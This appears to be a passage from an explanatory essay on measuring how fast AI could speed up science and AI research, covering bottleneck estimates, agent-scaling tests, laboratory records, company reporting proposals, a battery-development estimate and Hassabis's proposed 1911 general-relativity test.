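|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks AI takes over in a laboratory science | Nearly all | Well over half | Below half for years |
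| Gain from making half of the tasks 100 times as productive | No firm prediction | About 10 times | About 2 times |
| Progress by 1,000 times as many agents in a fixed time | No firm prediction | About 180 times | Levels off early |
| Rounds of experiments per success | One or two | A fraction of today's | Nearly as many as today |
| Time from design to result | Days | Weeks to months, and falling | Close to today's |
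| AI software progress on a fixed stock of chips | Keeps accelerating | Today's pace is enough | At most a few times today's pace |

Yudkowsky and Soares make no firm prediction in two of the rows because their argument depends on better thinking, not on how tasks combine or how many AIs there are. The measurement in the last row cannot separate the other two camps, because MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative projection does not require AI research to accelerate.

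### Measuring tasks and bottlenecks field by field

Jones proposes measuring the quantities in his model separately for each field. Researchers would list the field's tasks and compare how much AI and people achieve per dollar on each one. If an AI solves a problem for 50 cents and a person for $25, the AI is 50 times as cost-effective. AI takes over a task once it is as cost-effective as a person.

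Such lists already exist for some AI research. PaperBench, a 2025 test of whether AI can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, divides the work into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. The best AI at the time scored 21%. That score is out of date, but the method would also work for a chemistry project.

Jones warns against simply averaging such results. Averaging works for an exam, where a wrong answer loses only one mark, but in research the weakest tasks hold back the rest.

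To estimate θ, the strength of the bottlenecks, researchers would have to change one input at a time. They could give some laboratories AI that analyzes data ten times as fast, give others twice as much robot time, and compare how soon each group reaches the same goal. If analysis were half of the work, a tenfold speedup in analysis would make the whole project about 3.2 times as fast at θ = 0 and 1.8 times as fast at θ = −1. A trial with enough laboratories could detect that difference, and would provide much better evidence than the citations to papers by human coauthors that Jones has to rely on now.

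### Adding agents to one problem

In his July 2026 article for Epoch AI, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Fixing the time helps separate two effects that look alike in historical data: agents duplicating one another's work, and improvements getting harder to find as research goes on.

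If one agent's progress counts as 1, three assumptions would give very different results:

| Agents | No limit, with λ = 0.75 | Each tenfold increase adds the same amount | Only 100 can work usefully at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 32 | 3 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 178 | 4 | 32 |

Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination software to see how far the limit moves, which matters more for Trammell's argument than the current limit. Each agent would need its own computing power, or the test would measure a shortage of chips instead. A small problem might also run out of improvements before the agents interfered with one another, so a single result that levelled off would prove little. NanoGPT experiments are short, so the results would not carry over directly to research that has to wait for cells to grow.

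### Rounds, waiting times and failures

Automated laboratories could supply some of the most useful evidence with little extra effort, because their software already records when each step happens. They would need to publish the time from each design to its result, the number of rounds before a success, and the projects that failed. They tend to advertise how many experiments they run per day instead.

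Suppose a major advance in some field used to take ten rounds of one year each. Cutting that to three rounds of four months would make progress ten times as fast, the speedup expected under the few-years view. Making progress 120 times as fast would require success in a single one-month round, or in three rounds of ten days. If AI only cut the work to seven rounds of ten months, the advance would still take almost six years. Comparing successive projects on similar problems would show which of these speedups a field was getting.

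The comparison must be with skilled scientists, not random choice. The laboratory should also announce its targets in advance, because otherwise it could report only the easy ones.

### What AI companies could report

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report on their own research in a standard form. The reports would cover how much of the research AI does and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. They would also show how companies split their research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI researchers. Economists need this breakdown to estimate the returns to research effort. Existing rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to report.

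Companies publish some figures voluntarily, but these mostly measure activity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models, but this doesn't show how much better the decisions were. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that AI used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. That share may have been close to zero at the start, and it measures how much computing power the AI used rather than what it achieved.

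Comparing the share of research that AI does with the pace of software progress would be more informative. If computing power is as severe a bottleneck as Epoch AI's value of −0.4 for θ implies, efficiency that now doubles every 4.5 months could never double faster than about every three weeks on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling times fell below that limit and kept shrinking, that would be strong evidence against such a severe bottleneck.

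Cotra would also track the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, because requiring people to approve every change limits the speed of development. She wants companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, instead of waiting until they release a product. Companies may resist, since the scores would embarrass them if progress were slow and attract imitators if it were fast.

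### Epoch AI's three steps, applied to a battery

None of these measurements gives a date for a particular invention. Epoch AI's July 2026 essay calling for separate estimates for each technology proposes defining the technology precisely, stating what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and then estimating how long that AI would need. A household battery is a simple example, with numbers chosen only for illustration.

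1. **The technology.** The battery uses sodium and iron instead of lithium, and keeps 80% of its capacity after 5,000 charges. The clock stops when one has passed that test.
2. **The AI.** There are 100,000 AIs as good as the best battery scientists, thinking 30 times as fast. They have plenty of today's laboratory equipment but no new kinds of robot.
3. **The time.** They need eight rounds, each with a week to make the batteries. At two hours for each charge and discharge, a full test takes about 14 months. A test of the first 100 charges takes about eight days.

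If the first 100 charges predict the rest well enough to guide the search, eight rounds take four months, and a full test of the best battery brings the total to 18 months. Someone who trusted the prediction completely would skip the full test and finish in four months. If they instead thought that short tests mislead for an unfamiliar chemistry, they would run the full test in every round and take more than nine years.

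The answer depends mostly on how well a battery's first 100 charges predict the next 4,900. Researchers could find out by making predictions for several new chemistries now and checking them 14 months later. Even the full 5,000-charge test could miss damage that comes with age, because it squeezes almost 14 years of daily charging into 14 months.

Epoch AI cites two successes to answer the objection that such exercises are hopeless. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it hand-picked these examples. They also show that people can work out what is possible, which is easier than working out how long it will take.

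Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI replies that if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This reasoning can give a maximum time but not a minimum, because even if the expert-level AIs would need nine years, a superintelligence might find a shortcut that the estimate left out.

### Could an AI trained on 1911 find general relativity?

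Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of how far reasoning can go without new experiments. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider an AI that succeeded to be AGI.

Many of the ingredients were in print by then. Einstein had already published his idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. If an AI put them together, that would still be strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that existing data can hold the answer to a deep question. It would also go beyond the mathematical results of 2026, because the AI would have to judge which theory fits the world as well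 as work out what follows from it.

Success would not show that an AI could find a new battery or drug as quickly, because those discoveries may depend on facts nobody has measured. The testers would also know the answer, and even asking about gravity would give the AI a large hint. If the AI produced a thousand theories that included general relativity, the result would mean little unless it also ranked general relativity near the top.

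Later knowledge could leak into the training data through a misdated document or a modern preface to an old book. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than companies now use to train models. A test closer to the dispute would be to train an AI on data up to 2015, for instance, and ask it which of the drugs and materials tested afterwards worked.

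### Early and late warnings

| Measurement | What exists in late 2026 | What researchers could add now | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task shares | Rough counts, and benchmarks for AI research | Task lists and costs for laboratory sciences | Early |
| Bottleneck strength | Estimates from human coauthors and factories | Trials that vary AI and laboratory time | Early, but trials take months or years |
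| Larger teams of agents | Small, short tests | Runs with hundreds or thousands of agents | Early |
| Rounds and time to result | Accounts of single projects | Standard records that include failures | Early for each field |
| Estimates for single technologies | Binder's solar design | Many more, with stated AI assumptions | Early, but only as good as the assumptions |
| The 1911 test | A proposal | A trial run with checks for leaks | Early, for theory only |
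| Company reports | Voluntary and uneven figures | Standard figures every few months | Months at most |
| Economic growth and life expectancy | Official statistics | Little | Too late |

Company reports are the most direct evidence of an intelligence explosion, but they might leave little time to act. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the first doubling of AI efficiency after full automation takes 4.5 months and the second about 3.4. An observer would need almost eight months to see that the doublings were getting shorter, and progress would be ten times as fast about nine months after that. If companies reported only once a year, the observer might have five months before progress reached that speed. Cotra calls observed productivity inside the companies a "very late but also very clear signal", and Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare their response before it appears.

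If physical research is slow, there would be more time to detect a speed-up before its effects spread. A jump in laboratory productivity would appear in the records of individual projects before most of the resulting products reached anyone, and years before it could raise life expectancy. But laboratories would have to start keeping comparable records now, because recognising a tenfold speed-up requires knowing how long the same work took before.
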